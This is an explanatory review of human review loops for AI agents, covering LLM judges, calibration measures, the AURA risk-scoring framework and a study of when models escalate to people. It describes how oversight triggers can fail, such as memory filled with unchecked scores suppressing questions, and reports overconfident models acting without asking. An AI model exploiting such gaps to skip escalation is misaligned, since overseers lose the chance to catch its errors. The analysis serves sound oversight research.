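# Human review of AI agent decisions: when systems ask, what they ask, and what the answers change

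## What the review loop is and what calibration means

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal, such as filling in forms, running commands, sending messages or issuing refunds. Some of those actions are hard to undo, so developers often add an evaluator, which scores a proposed action before it happens or an output afterwards. The evaluator is often a large language model (LLM) prompted to return a verdict or a score, and is then called an LLM judge. When the score is too unreliable to act on, the system stops and sends the case to a human reviewer, called the operator. This step is called escalation. In more ambitious designs, the system also saves the operator's reply in a memory of past cases, answers and rules, which the evaluator uses when it scores the next case. This is meant to improve the evaluator with each answer.

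Sending every case to a person is rarely practical. Bousetouane (2026), in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, distinguishes a human in the loop, who acts inside each decision, from a human on the loop, who watches automated decisions and steps in when something looks wrong. He argues for a third arrangement, in which experts write the test scenarios and scoring rules beforehand and stay out of the individual runs, because nobody can read every run for every combination of model version, prompt, tool and policy. Bousetouane is affiliated with the maker of the software that implements his proposal, but his point about the number of runs holds regardless. Selective escalation is a compromise in which the operator decides a few cases and, through the memory, writes some of the rules for the rest.

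### One pass through the loop

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) gives the example of a web agent that is opening an account for a user and is about to submit a form with personal data to an untrusted site. The evaluator gives this action a risk score of 0.58. The system would let the form through if the score were below 0.30, require a safeguard first if it were between 0.30 and 0.60, and block the form or hand it to a person at 0.60 or above. These cut-offs are called thresholds, and the trigger is the rule that uses them to determine whether a case goes to the operator.

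Here the agent pauses and asks the user to confirm which email address to use for this site. Once the user answers, the evaluator can rescore the form, and the agent submits it. The user's answers also affect later sign-ups. If the user keeps approving sign-ups after a notification, later low-risk ones can go ahead without a prompt, but a user who never allows automatic submission is prompted every time. Satta Chiris and Mishra use this sequence to illustrate AURA, a full design for asking, rescoring and remembering. They list benefits such as fewer unintended registrations but give no figures.

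### Approval, clarification and comment

When the agent pauses, the system can make different kinds of request. It can request approval of an action ("May I submit this form?"), clarification of a missing fact ("Which email address should I use?"), or a label or comment on the evaluator's own verdict ("This form got a medium risk rating because the site is unfamiliar; is that rating right?"). People probably confuse these requests because they all interrupt the same person, often in the same pop-up window.

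Several designers have drawn similar distinctions. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 397 tasks for testing agents that work with people, distinguishes clarification, which acts on the input, from feedback, which acts on the output, and control, which acts on the action. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal agents, separates permission requests from questions about missing information, although both run through one component that halts the agent until a reply comes. According to *Feedback by Design* (2026), feedback in human-AI interaction research usually means information that people give after the system has acted, either explicitly (ratings, corrections) or implicitly (clicks, skips). A comment on a verdict is narrower than any of these kinds of feedback because it is about the evaluator's score. A user who rewrites an agent's draft email has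 corrected the agent, but someone still has to compare the correction with the evaluator's score to find out whether the score was right.

A label on a verdict is the most informative thing a system can request, because it pairs a human judgement with a machine judgement on the same case, and enough of these pairs show how the evaluator errs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such pairs to estimate a judge's sensitivity (the share of truly good outputs that it passes) and specificity (the share of truly bad ones that it fails). A comment adds the reason for the label, such as "this is fine, our company owns that domain", which can apply to future cases that the label alone would not cover.

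Clarification gives the evaluator a fact about the world. The evaluator may be able to reuse that fact, as with a preferred email address, but it doesn't show whether the earlier score was right. If the risk score drops from 0.58 to 0.20 once the address is known, 0.58 may still have been the right score given the information available at the time.

Approval is the ambiguous answer. A user might say "yes" because the form is harmless and should never have reached them, because they accept the risk, or because they clicked without reading. The score was too high only in the first case. A system that loosens later checks after repeated approvals, as in the sign-up example, treats every "yes" as the first case.

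Approval is still useful when no evaluator learns from it, because it can stop a bad action. Wu and colleagues compared agents running alone with agents working in equal partnership with a user. On the 35 tasks that called for authorization, the share of safe runs was 26.9 percentage points higher with the partnership, averaged over five models. A run counted as safe when no protected action went through without approval, so much of the gain follows almost by definition from giving the agent someone to ask. The user was also simulated by an LLM (GPT-4.1 by default). The figure measures the agent's conduct, not whether an evaluator learned anything.

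### Accuracy, agreement and calibration

Whether review improves an evaluator depends on which property is measured. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. Agreement is the share that match human reviewers' verdicts, and it often stands in for accuracy when there is no independent answer key. An evaluator is calibrated if the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. The calibration of a risk score such as 0.58 can be assessed only once somebody ties the score to an outcome that can be counted. Until then the score is not a probability, and 0.58 does not mean that 58 in 100 such forms end badly.

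Raw agreement is easy to inflate. In one validation sample in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), an LLM judge and the human authors gave the same label to 102 of 105 responses. The judge had simply called every response faithful, and so missed all three that the authors had marked as inaccurate. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

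$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from how often each side uses each label. For a judge that always gives the same label, $p_e$ equals $p_o$ and kappa is zero, even if the observed agreement is 97%.

The word "calibration" is also sometimes used to mean agreement with human reviewers, which adds to the confusion. In the "judge calibration" section of *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys and three candidate LLM judges scored 341 rubric items. The judges reached kappas of 0.708 to 0.726 against the attorneys' majority label, compared with 0.644 for the attorneys themselves. This is good agreement, but it doesn't show whether a judge that reports 90% confidence is right 90% of the time.

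A small example shows how the measures come apart. Suppose an evaluator gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

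$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.90-0.80| + \tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.60-0.60| = 0.05$$

The Brier score is the mean, over all verdicts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The 90% group contributes 80 × 0.1² + 20 × 0.9² = 17 and the 60% group contributes 60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6² = 24, so the score is 41 / 200 = 0.205. If the stated probability for the 90% group were changed to 80% and every verdict stayed the same, that group's contribution would fall to 80 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.8² = 16, and the Brier score would fall to 0.200.

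| Situation | Share right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first stated (90% and 60%) | 70% | 0.05 | 0.205 |
| First group restated at 80% | 70% | 0 | 0.200 |
| All 200 verdicts stated at 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 |
| As first stated, but ten more of the 60% verdicts right | 75% | 0.10 | 0.195 |

Restating the confidence fixed the calibration but changed no verdicts, so accuracy and agreement with any human reviewer stayed the same. In the last row, accuracy rises but calibration gets worse, because the 60% group is now right 70% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 75% in that row because one group's overconfidence offsets the other's underconfidence. ECE measures the gap in each group separately to keep these errors from canceling out. Agreement can also rise while accuracy falls, as when an evaluator learns to copy a reviewer's mistake.

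The row with 70% throughout shows that calibration alone is not enough. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that a constant confidence equal to the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about which verdicts are likelier to be right. The Brier score penalizes this because it combines calibration with resolution, the ability to separate likely successes from likely failures. A trigger needs both calibration and resolution. If a rule escalates everything below 85%, the first group passes under the original confidences, and no person sees its 20 errors. After the restatement, the whole group goes to the operator. If every verdict carries 70%, no threshold can pick out the doubtful ones, so the operator gets either every verdict or none.

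Accuracy and calibration also vary separately among real LLM judges. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 14 models choose the correct one of two responses and state their confidence. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were about equally accurate (64.3% and 63.1%), but their calibration errors were 0.18 and 0.26. Gemini 2.5 Flash was much less accurate than GPT-4.1-mini (39.4% against 55.7%) but had a slightly smaller calibration error.

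Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them newer, on multiple-choice questions. Five had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. The evidence is weaker for their headline finding, that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, because the Brier scores of the two models compared both round to 0.103. GPT-6 Luna was still overconfident in a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Some of the legal questions had no correct option listed, and the model picked one of the options anyway in 60% of those, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Abstaining when stated confidence was below 0.90 removed many of the wrong picks, but finding a threshold that works requires labelled data.

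A calibration measure also has to specify whose answer counts as right. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven LLMs label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech and state their confidence. The calibration error was at most 0.096 when measured against another run of the same model, but 0.218 for offensive language and 0.163 for hate speech when measured against an individual human annotator. The stated confidence was therefore a fair predictor of whether the model would repeat its label, but a poor predictor of whether a person would agree. An evaluator that learns from an operator is calibrated against that operator's judgement, so a low calibration error would not show that the operator is right.

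A judge that is calibrated on one mix of tasks may not be calibrated on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) therefore treats calibration as a property of a judge on a particular mix of tasks. After the tasks change, a judge can still rank answers in the same order even though the answers it scores at 0.8 are no longer right 80% of the time. Afrin and Shihab tested corrections to the stated confidence across eight kinds of task, mostly with small open models as judges. A correction fitted on 16 labelled cases from the new task did harm in 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for a somewhat more flexible correction fitted on the old task. A few labels from the new task can apparently help considerably, which is encouraging for efforts to learn from an operator's answers.

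### Uncertainty that an answer can reduce

Whether an answer helps also depends on why the evaluator was unsure. Epistemic uncertainty comes from something the evaluator doesn't know, such as who owns the site behind the sign-up form, and more information can reduce it.

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in answers that remains no matter how much one learns. For example, two competent reviewers can know all the facts and still disagree about whether a form asks for too much. An evaluator can at best report that spread accurately.

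Lin and colleagues stress that the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. An agent that lacks knowledge has reason to look something up or defer to someone else, while an agent given an ambiguous request has reason to ask the user to clarify. A single confidence score cannot distinguish the two. Lin and colleagues classify an underspecified instruction as aleatoric uncertainty, even though one question to the user may resolve it. They concede that the distinction is less clear when an agent can act to get more information, for instance by repeating a query to an unreliable tool.

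Three questions are enough to describe any system of this kind and compare it with others: what triggers it to ask, what it asks, and what the answer changes. In the sign-up example, the trigger is a risk score in a middle band, which may or may not track the evaluator's chance of being wrong. The system asks for a fact and for consent, but doesn't mention the score. The answer changes the form immediately and the user's stored preferences later. It is harder to tell whether the answer also makes the next score better calibrated, partly because answers exist only for the cases that the trigger selected.

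## AURA: a full design for asking, rescoring and remembering

AURA (Agent aUtonomy Risk Assessment) combines asking, rescoring and remembering in one design. Satta Chiris and Mishra, of the University of Exeter, published it in October 2025. They describe it as an open-source Python framework that can run inside the agent's code or as a web service, with a browser interface for assessing an agent before deployment.

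### From an action to a gamma score

AURA first breaks an agent's work into actions, such as submitting a form. For each action, it lists contexts (circumstances that affect the risk) and dimensions (kinds of risk to check for). In the sign-up example from the previous section, the contexts include how trustworthy the site is, whether the user is verified, the time of day and the purpose of the action. The dimensions are consent, autonomy, reversibility, cascading impact (whether one mistake sets off others) and privacy. Each relevant context-dimension pair, such as privacy on an untrusted site, gets a score $s_{c,d}$ from 0 to 1 and a weight $w_{c,d}$. A person or an LLM can supply the scores.

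The raw gamma score is the weighted sum of these scores. Normalised gamma divides that sum by the total weight, $U_{\text{tot}}$:

$$\gamma_{\text{action}} = \sum_{c}\sum_{d} w_{c,d}\,s_{c,d} \qquad\qquad \gamma_{\text{norm}} = 100 \times \frac{\gamma_{\text{action}}}{U_{\text{tot}}}$$

Normalised gamma is therefore a weighted average of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. Satta Chiris and Mishra also write it on a scale from 0 to 1, so the sign-up form's gamma of 0.58 equals 58 on the first scale.

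AURA's risk dimensions come from a comparison of eleven governance frameworks, including the EU AI Act and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. Accountability appears in all eleven, fairness in ten, and privacy and human oversight in nine. This overlap is a decent reason to check for these risks, but it is little help in choosing their weights. For example, we can't work out from fairness appearing in ten frameworks how much a fairness score of 0.7 adds to the chance that something goes wrong.

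Developers can add dimensions for their own field or for a single action, and an LLM can generate them at run time. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest, as one possible split, giving 50% of the weight to the core dimensions, 40% to field-specific ones and 10% to action-specific ones. Under that split, a danger specific to one action can add at most 10 points to gamma, so AURA would automatically approve an action that had the highest possible score for that danger and zero for everything else.

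The sign-up case gives scores for the top three dimensions only: 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility. To follow the arithmetic, assume 0.45 for cascading impact and 0.38 for privacy, and give each dimension a weight of 1. These two scores and the equal weights are assumptions, chosen to reproduce the reported gamma:

$$\gamma_{\text{norm}} = 100 \times \frac{0.80+0.72+0.55+0.45+0.38}{5} = 100 \times \frac{2.90}{5} = 58$$

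The paper has two special cases, equal weighting and frequency weighting, which gives a dimension more weight the more contexts it applies in. Suppose consent applies in all four of the contexts listed above, with an average score of 0.80, and each other dimension applies in only one. The weighted sum is then 4 × 0.80 + 2.10 = 5.30, the total weight is 8, and gamma is 66. The change in weighting alone has moved the form from the middle band into the one where AURA calls a person. Splitting one context into two could have a similar effect.

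### The bands and the variance

The sign-up example's thresholds of 30 and 60 on the 100-point scale separate the paper's three sample bands: approve, mitigate and escalate. A mitigation is a safeguard that runs when its condition holds, such as blocking an upload or having a second agent check a marketing post. For the sign-up form, the mitigation is the request to confirm the email address, plus an identity check if the user is unverified. Satta Chiris and Mishra aren't entirely consistent about the top band, because their list of default mitigations has AURA block an action at 60 or above instead of escalating it.

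An average can hide a serious risk. Suppose an action has ten equally weighted dimensions, nine with a score of 0.1 and one with a score of 1.0. Gamma is 19, well inside the band for automatic approval. AURA therefore also computes the weighted variance of the scores around their mean $\bar{s}_w$, and a concentration coefficient based on it:

$$\sigma_\gamma^2 = \frac{1}{U_{\text{tot}}}\sum_{c}\sum_{d} w_{c,d}\,(s_{c,d}-\bar{s}_w)^2 \qquad\qquad C_{\text{conc}} = 200 \times \sigma_\gamma$$

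Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the coefficient runs from 0 to 100. In the example with ten dimensions, the variance is about 0.073 and the coefficient 54.

Satta Chiris and Mishra use gamma and its variance together to choose a response. When both are low, light monitoring is enough. When gamma is low but the variance is high, they recommend a targeted review of the outliers, which is the right treatment for the example. When gamma is high and the variance is low, the risk is spread widely and needs broad mitigations. When both are high, the strongest mitigations should go to the worst pairs. This is a sensible use of the variance, but the sample bands are based only on gamma and would let the example through, and the paper doesn't say how large a variance has to be to count as high.

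For the sign-up form, the reported variance is 0.07, but the five scores above give only 0.025. Changing the two assumed scores wouldn't close the gap, because with five equally weighted scores, a mean of 0.58 and no unreported score above 0.55, the variance can't exceed about 0.032. The rest must come from unequal weights or from differences between contexts within a dimension, such as a much worse consent score on an untrusted site than in the evening. The published example doesn't include enough detail to tell which.

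### When AURA asks a person

AURA has two main routes to a person. A high gamma sends the action to someone who can decide on it, however sure the evaluator is of the score. The other route is meant for doubtful scores and leads to open-ended questions. Its four triggers are the variance of gamma, sparse matches in memory, conflicting scores between contexts, and explicit rules in memory that require human review. When one of them fires, AURA flags the relevant part of the assessment and writes a question about it.

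The variance is a poor measure of doubt, even though the sign-up example labels it "uncertainty". Suppose an evaluator who knows nothing about a site scores all five dimensions 0.5. Gamma is 50 and the variance is zero. Another evaluator has read the site's terms, looked up its owner and found good reasons to score half of the weight at 0.1 and the other half at 0.9. Gamma is again 50, but the variance is 0.16 and the concentration coefficient is 80. A variance trigger would send the well-researched assessment to the operator but not the guess.

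The variance measures how unevenly the risk is spread, not how little the evaluator knows. Uneven cases may still be worth sending to a person, since a single severe risk can deserve attention even when everybody understands it. But the person's answer won't necessarily reduce epistemic uncertainty, because there may have been none to begin with.

To detect ignorance, a system has to check how certain each score is. One way is to repeat the assessment and see whether the result changes. HKU SPACE's *Can your governance keep pace with your AI ambitions?* describes AIRI, a tool for checking agents against governance requirements, which runs each evaluation several times and calls for human review when the conclusions differ too much. That would catch an evaluator that gives 0.5 in one run and 0.9 in the next, but not one that gives the same baseless 0.5 every time. Disagreement between runs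 also differs from disagreement between people, and separating the two takes further work.

Sparse memory matches are a closer measure of AURA's ignorance. If AURA has stored nothing similar to an action, it has little experience to draw on, and a person's answer could well help. But AURA saves each new action after assessing it, whether the scores came from a person or an LLM. A web agent that signs up at fifty similar sites could therefore fill the memory with fifty assessments that nobody has checked. AURA would then find plenty of matches for the next sign-up, and this trigger would not fire. The number of matches would be a better guide if it counted only entries that a person had reviewed.

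Conflicting context scores are harder to interpret because Satta Chiris and Mishra don't define a conflict. A privacy score of 0.9 on an untrusted site and one of 0.1 on the company's own site may both be correct. It would be more worrying if two stored assessments of the same form on the same site disagreed. An explicit rule, such as "always ask before sending an attachment", is probably the most dependable of the four triggers because it doesn't involve estimating uncertainty, but it works only for cases that someone has thought of in advance.

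In the sign-up case, none of these triggers has to fire. Gamma is 58, just below the escalation band, and the request to confirm an email address is a fixed step of the mitigation for that score, not an open-ended question about a doubtful part of the assessment. The paper's main worked example therefore shows AURA pausing an agent and storing a user's preferences, but not the question step or the rescoring that should follow.

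### What an answer changes

The questions cover ambiguous dimensions, the relative importance of different risks, and whether a mitigation is relevant. According to Satta Chiris and Mishra, AURA can use the answers to add contexts and dimensions, change weights, correct scores and refine mitigations while the assessment is still open. It rescores only the affected parts, which saves time and keeps the operator's earlier corrections in place.

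Suppose AURA asks what the user should know before giving this site an email address, and the operator replies that the site sells its mailing list. The obvious correction is to raise the privacy score, say from the assumed 0.38 to 0.90. That adds 0.52 to one of five equally weighted scores:

$$\gamma_{\text{norm}} = 58 + 100 \times \frac{0.90-0.38}{5} = 68.4$$

The form is now in the escalation band. A much smaller correction would have been enough, since raising any one of the five scores by 0.10 takes gamma from 58 to 60. When a case is this close to the threshold, one answer can decide whether the agent proceeds after a safeguard or waits for a person.

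But the operator wrote a sentence rather than a number, so AURA could turn it into several different changes. The table applies four of them to the assumed scores.

| How AURA treats the answer | Change to the assessment | New gamma | Sample band |
|---|---|---|---|
| The privacy score was too low | Privacy rises from 0.38 to 0.90 | 68.4 | Escalate |
| A dimension was missing | "Resale of data" joins the list with a score of 0.90 | 63.3 | Escalate |
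| Privacy deserves more weight | The weight of privacy doubles | 54.7 | Mitigate |
| The safeguard was wrong | The agent uses a disposable email address | 58.0 | Mitigate |

The third row is the most troubling, because gamma falls after the operator warns that privacy matters more than AURA had assumed. Privacy's old score of 0.38 was below the average, so giving it more weight lowers the average. An LLM that reads the answer could avoid this by also raising the score, but the paper has no rule requiring this, or for how far to raise a score. The move to 0.90 is an assumption. Another model, or the same model on another day, might have chosen 0.60, which would put gamma at 62.4.

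The operator's correction supplies a fact that the evaluator lacked and raises the privacy score from 0.38 to 0.90. The variance of the five scores, which is labelled "uncertainty", also rises slightly, from 0.025 to 0.027. A system that kept asking until the variance fell could therefore ask again.

### What AURA remembers

The memory is meant to reduce both computing time and the number of questions. AURA stores each assessed action as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for actions with similar meanings, along with the action's overall gamma score and the contribution of each context and dimension. It stores mitigations separately, with the conditions that activate them.

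When a new action arrives, AURA searches for stored actions whose similarity exceeds a threshold and consults several of the closest ones. What happens next depends on the match:

- After an exact match, AURA reuses the stored scores and mitigations without computing anything. If the agent meets the same form on the same site the next day, the score of 68.4 comes straight from memory.
- After a near match, AURA works out which contexts differ, rescores only those, and keeps the rest. If the user has verified their identity since the last sign-up, only the scores that depend on verification need to change.
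- With no match, AURA assesses the action from scratch, with a person or an LLM supplying the scores.

Storing the separate contributions is a good idea, because it lets an answer about privacy affect later actions without carrying over everything else about the old case. The risk is in deciding which actions count as similar. Two sign-up forms may have almost the same embedding even though the second also asks for a passport number. Unless AURA recorded the requested fields as a context, it could miss this difference and reuse a score that no longer fits. Satta Chiris and Mishra acknowledge that making the memory work for new and changing tasks is still an open challenge, especially with sparse or adversarial data.

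AURA also does not store an action that is too similar to an existing entry. This keeps the memory small, but if an operator's answer changes the score of a familiar action, AURA has to overwrite the old entry because the rule would reject a second one. The paper doesn't explain how to choose between contradictory answers from two operators about the same action, or whether a later answer should always replace an earlier one.

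A wrong answer can do lasting damage in AURA. If an operator mistakenly says that a site belongs to their company, every exact match will repeat the low score, and the memory match will make the case look familiar. People can correct such errors through a separate interface, called Agent-to-Human, which lets them inspect the memory and add, change or delete entries and mitigations, one at a time or in bulk. Entries can also expire. In the sign-up example, the user's preferences (explain first, confirm by push notification, never submit personal data automatically) last for 180 days.

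These controls let an operator who notices the error substantially change what AURA does later. Deleting the entry for the misidentified site stops AURA from consulting it again, but AURA may already have used it to score near matches and saved those as separate entries. The paper calls for a record of who decided what and why, which would help someone trace the resulting errors, but it describes no step for finding and rescoring entries based on a deleted one.

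Satta Chiris and Mishra expect the need for human intervention to fall as the memory grows, and they suggest replacing human checks with automatic approval once a system is reliable enough. They don't say how to measure that reliability. A drop in the number of questions wouldn't show that a system is reliable, because the number would also fall if AURA were filling its memory with unchecked scores.

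### Why gamma isn't a probability

Nobody can assess gamma's calibration until someone ties it to an outcome. Gamma is also a weighted average, so unlike a probability of harm, it can change just because the list of dimensions changes. If an operator adds a sixth, harmless dimension to the sign-up form's assessment and scores it 0.10, gamma falls from 58 to 50, even though the form is just as risky as before.

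Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, show what the missing step involves. NEXUS checks an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. Part of it is a risk score based on nine features of the plan, such as its length, its cost and whether it contains irreversible steps. They trained this score on plans with a safe or unsafe label and then adjusted it with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the raw score $s$ to the probability of the unsafe label:

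$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ come from labelled plans that were not used to fit the raw score. This step reduced the expected calibration error to 0.013, about 6.5 times lower than before. Hossain and colleagues tested their own system on synthetic plans generated from nine templates, and fitted the curve on only 60 of them. They treat their results on such plans as upper bounds. Still, unlike gamma, their score estimates how often plans like the one being scored carry an unsafe label.

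When a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, NEXUS also uses the score to decide whether to block it or ask the user to confirm. It blocks plans that score 0.75 or higher. Compared with the rules alone, this moved 35 of 128 test plans from confirmation to blocking, and all 35 were labelled as plans to block. The share of plans that got the right kind of response rose from 37% to 64%. Platt scaling lets a developer understand what a cut-off of 0.75 means, but it isn't the only way to get this improvement. It keeps the plans in the same order, so a suitable cut-off on the raw score would have separated them equally well.

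Someone could fit a similar curve for gamma, but they would first have to choose which outcome it should predict. "A reviewer says that the form should not have gone out" and "the user closes the account within a month" would give different curves. They would also need labels for many forms, and AURA's questions aren't designed to collect them. An operator who explains that a site sells its mailing list makes the privacy score more accurate, but doesn't say whether the overall score of 58 was right. The correction does show how far the evaluator's privacy score was from the operator's, which could be useful if AURA kept both scores. Later answers can also change the weights and dimensions, so a curve fitted in March may be inaccurate by June.

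### Specification, code and tests

Another team could rebuild AURA's arithmetic from the paper, but it would have to invent much of the review loop. The paper leaves out the levels that trigger questions, the prompts that generate them, and the rule that turns an answer into new scores or weights. It mentions that users can adjust the thresholds for human review but suggests no values.

The appendix lists AURA's commands for assessing an action, running a mitigation, updating or deleting a stored action, and exporting or clearing the memory. One setting controls how similar an action can be to a stored one before AURA stops saving it automatically. No listed command sends an operator a question or submits an answer, and no listed setting controls when to ask. The web interface is supposed to include these functions.

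*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), a paper on risks that build up over several steps of an agent's work, describes a similar scoring step in more detail than AURA does. It includes a template of the prompt with which an LLM scores a tool call, with cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.6, like AURA's, and a third at 0.85. It also reports that its full method, using GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, flagged 36.7% of the harmless cases and missed 3.9% of the risky ones. Developers can use error rates like these to estimate how many needless interruptions a trigger would cause, but they can't make that estimate for AURA's trigger.

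Satta Chiris and Mishra report no experiment on the review loop. They write that they tested several approaches to memory and present the most promising, but they give no results. They also give no figures for the benefits in the sign-up case, which is best read as an illustration of how the parts should fit together. The appendix includes a command that runs AURA against annotated data, so a developer could compare its assessments with human labels before and after a round of answers. This would directly test whether the answers help, if the labelled cases were different from those the operator had just explained.

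Later material doesn't supply the missing test. In the description of a conference talk, Satta Chiris says that AURA grew out of research and production deployments at Exeter. He promises attendees a reference scoring tool and example assessments, but links to no code and gives no results. Despite its name, *AURA-Eval* (2026) is a separate benchmark. It tests whether agents notice risks and act safely, using paired scenarios, one with a safe way to proceed and one without. It doesn't test gamma or what happens after an operator answers a question.

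The cut-offs of 30 and 60 are also untested. Satta Chiris and Mishra offer them as sample values and don't derive them from how often actions scoring above them cause harm, how severe that harm is, or how much operator time is worth spending to prevent it.

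## Act or Escalate: setting the threshold from costs

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a threshold for escalation from the two costs that AURA's cut-offs leave out, the cost of a mistake and the cost of a person's time. It then tests whether language models escalate close to that threshold. The agent has no memory, so a person's answer settles only the current case. The paper examines when a system should ask and how well it must estimate its own accuracy to make that decision correctly.

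### Deriving the threshold

In their model, an agent predicts a person's yes-or-no decision and is right with probability $p$. It can act on the prediction or escalate. Acting on a correct prediction costs nothing, acting on a wrong one costs $c_w$, and escalating costs $c_\ell$, the person's time and effort. The expected cost of acting is $(1-p)\,c_w$, so the agent should escalate when

$$c_\ell < (1-p)\,c_w \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w} = \tau^*$$

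If an error costs four times as much as a question, the threshold $\tau^*$ is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If a question costs 1 unit, acting at 70% confidence has an expected cost of 0.30 × 4 = 1.2, so the agent should ask. At 80%, the expected cost of acting is 0.8, so the agent should act. Only the ratio matters, so a developer can measure both costs in any common unit, such as minutes or dollars. The threshold is 50% at a ratio of 2, 90% at 10 and 98% at 50.

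The ratio can be hard to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies the same kind of rule to content moderation. It calculates the cost of review as the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly rate, which is fairly reliable. The cost of an error is much less certain because it is a projection of the revenue lost when customers leave over undetected errors. If a developer's ratio of 4 is off by a factor of two, the threshold should have been 50% or 87.5%.

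The derivation also assumes that the agent knows $p$. An agent whose estimate is always too high by $\mu$ compares $p+\mu$ with the threshold, so it acts whenever $p$ is at least $\tau^*-\mu$. With a 75% threshold and 10 points of overconfidence, it acts from 65% upwards, including on the 70% case above, where asking would have had a lower expected cost. Ten points of underconfidence would raise the effective threshold to 85% and make the agent ask unnecessarily. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. A developer who knew about a constant bias could cancel it by moving the cut-off, for the overconfident agent to a stated confidence of 85%, but the models in their experiment weren't wrong by a constant amount.

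### The thresholds that models use

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, two from each of four families. All were small or had open weights, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models. The four main datasets record whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved loan applications, whether crowd workers labelled Wikipedia comments as toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. These records served as the answer key. No reviewer took part, and "escalate" was one of the two options a model could choose.

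Each case took two turns. In the first, the model read the scenario and a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. It then gave a one-sentence explanation and a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate.

The hints came from a decision tree fitted to each dataset and let the researchers partly control how confident a model had reason to be. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju plotted each model's escalation rate against predictive accuracy, fitted a straight line, and found the accuracy at which the line crosses a 50% escalation rate. They call this accuracy the model's implicit threshold.

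The basic prompt didn't mention costs, so no threshold was the correct one. But each threshold does imply a cost ratio, $1/(1-p^*)$, which the last column works out:

| Model | Implicit threshold $p^*$ | Implied cost of an error, in questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
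| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

For the last two models, the fitted line is still above 50% at perfect accuracy, which no cost ratio can justify. Model size doesn't predict caution either, since the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model is less cautious. A developer who switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini for better predictions, leaving the prompt unchanged, would also get an agent that acts as if errors cost about a fifth as much.

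A single number is a crude summary of these curves. Under the cost rule, a model would escalate everything below its threshold and nothing above it. The actual escalation rates fell as accuracy rose, but several models' curves rose again in places. Two models could both cross 50% at the same accuracy even if one followed the rule closely and the other did hardly better than random.

To measure the models' self-estimated accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints. If a model escalates 30% of loan applications without a hint, and the same share when the hint gives an accuracy of 85%, they count 85% as its self-estimated accuracy. By this measure, 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%) were overconfident. The measure is indirect, so a model that escalates more just because it has less information would seem less confident in its accuracy than it is.

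GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was actually 78%. But in individual conditions its estimates ranged from 38 points too low (on loan approval) to 27 points too high (on toxic comments). With a target threshold of 75%, the first bias would raise the effective threshold to 113%, so the agent would escalate every loan application in that condition. The second would lower it to 48%, so the agent would act on comments that it gets wrong about half the time.

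Studies that ask models directly for their confidence also find overconfidence. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models predict whether they would solve a programming task before attempting it, and every model overestimated its success rate. Given those estimates, the models' choices about which tasks to accept were roughly rational. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeed 22% of the time predict a 77% success rate. With a threshold of 75%, an agent that reports 77% on every task would never ask. If it fails 78% of the time, its expected cost would be 0.78 × 4 = 3.12 per task, about three times the cost of asking every time.

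Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from their results. Each model was offered nine coding contracts in a row, gaining \$1 for each success and losing \$1 for each failure. The tasks were chosen so that the model had an even chance of being able to do each one. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. But its stated confidence fell much less, and it got no better at telling the tasks it could do from those it couldn't, so feedback had mostly made it more cautious. A system that learns from an operator may likewise make better decisions after feedback without becoming better calibrated.

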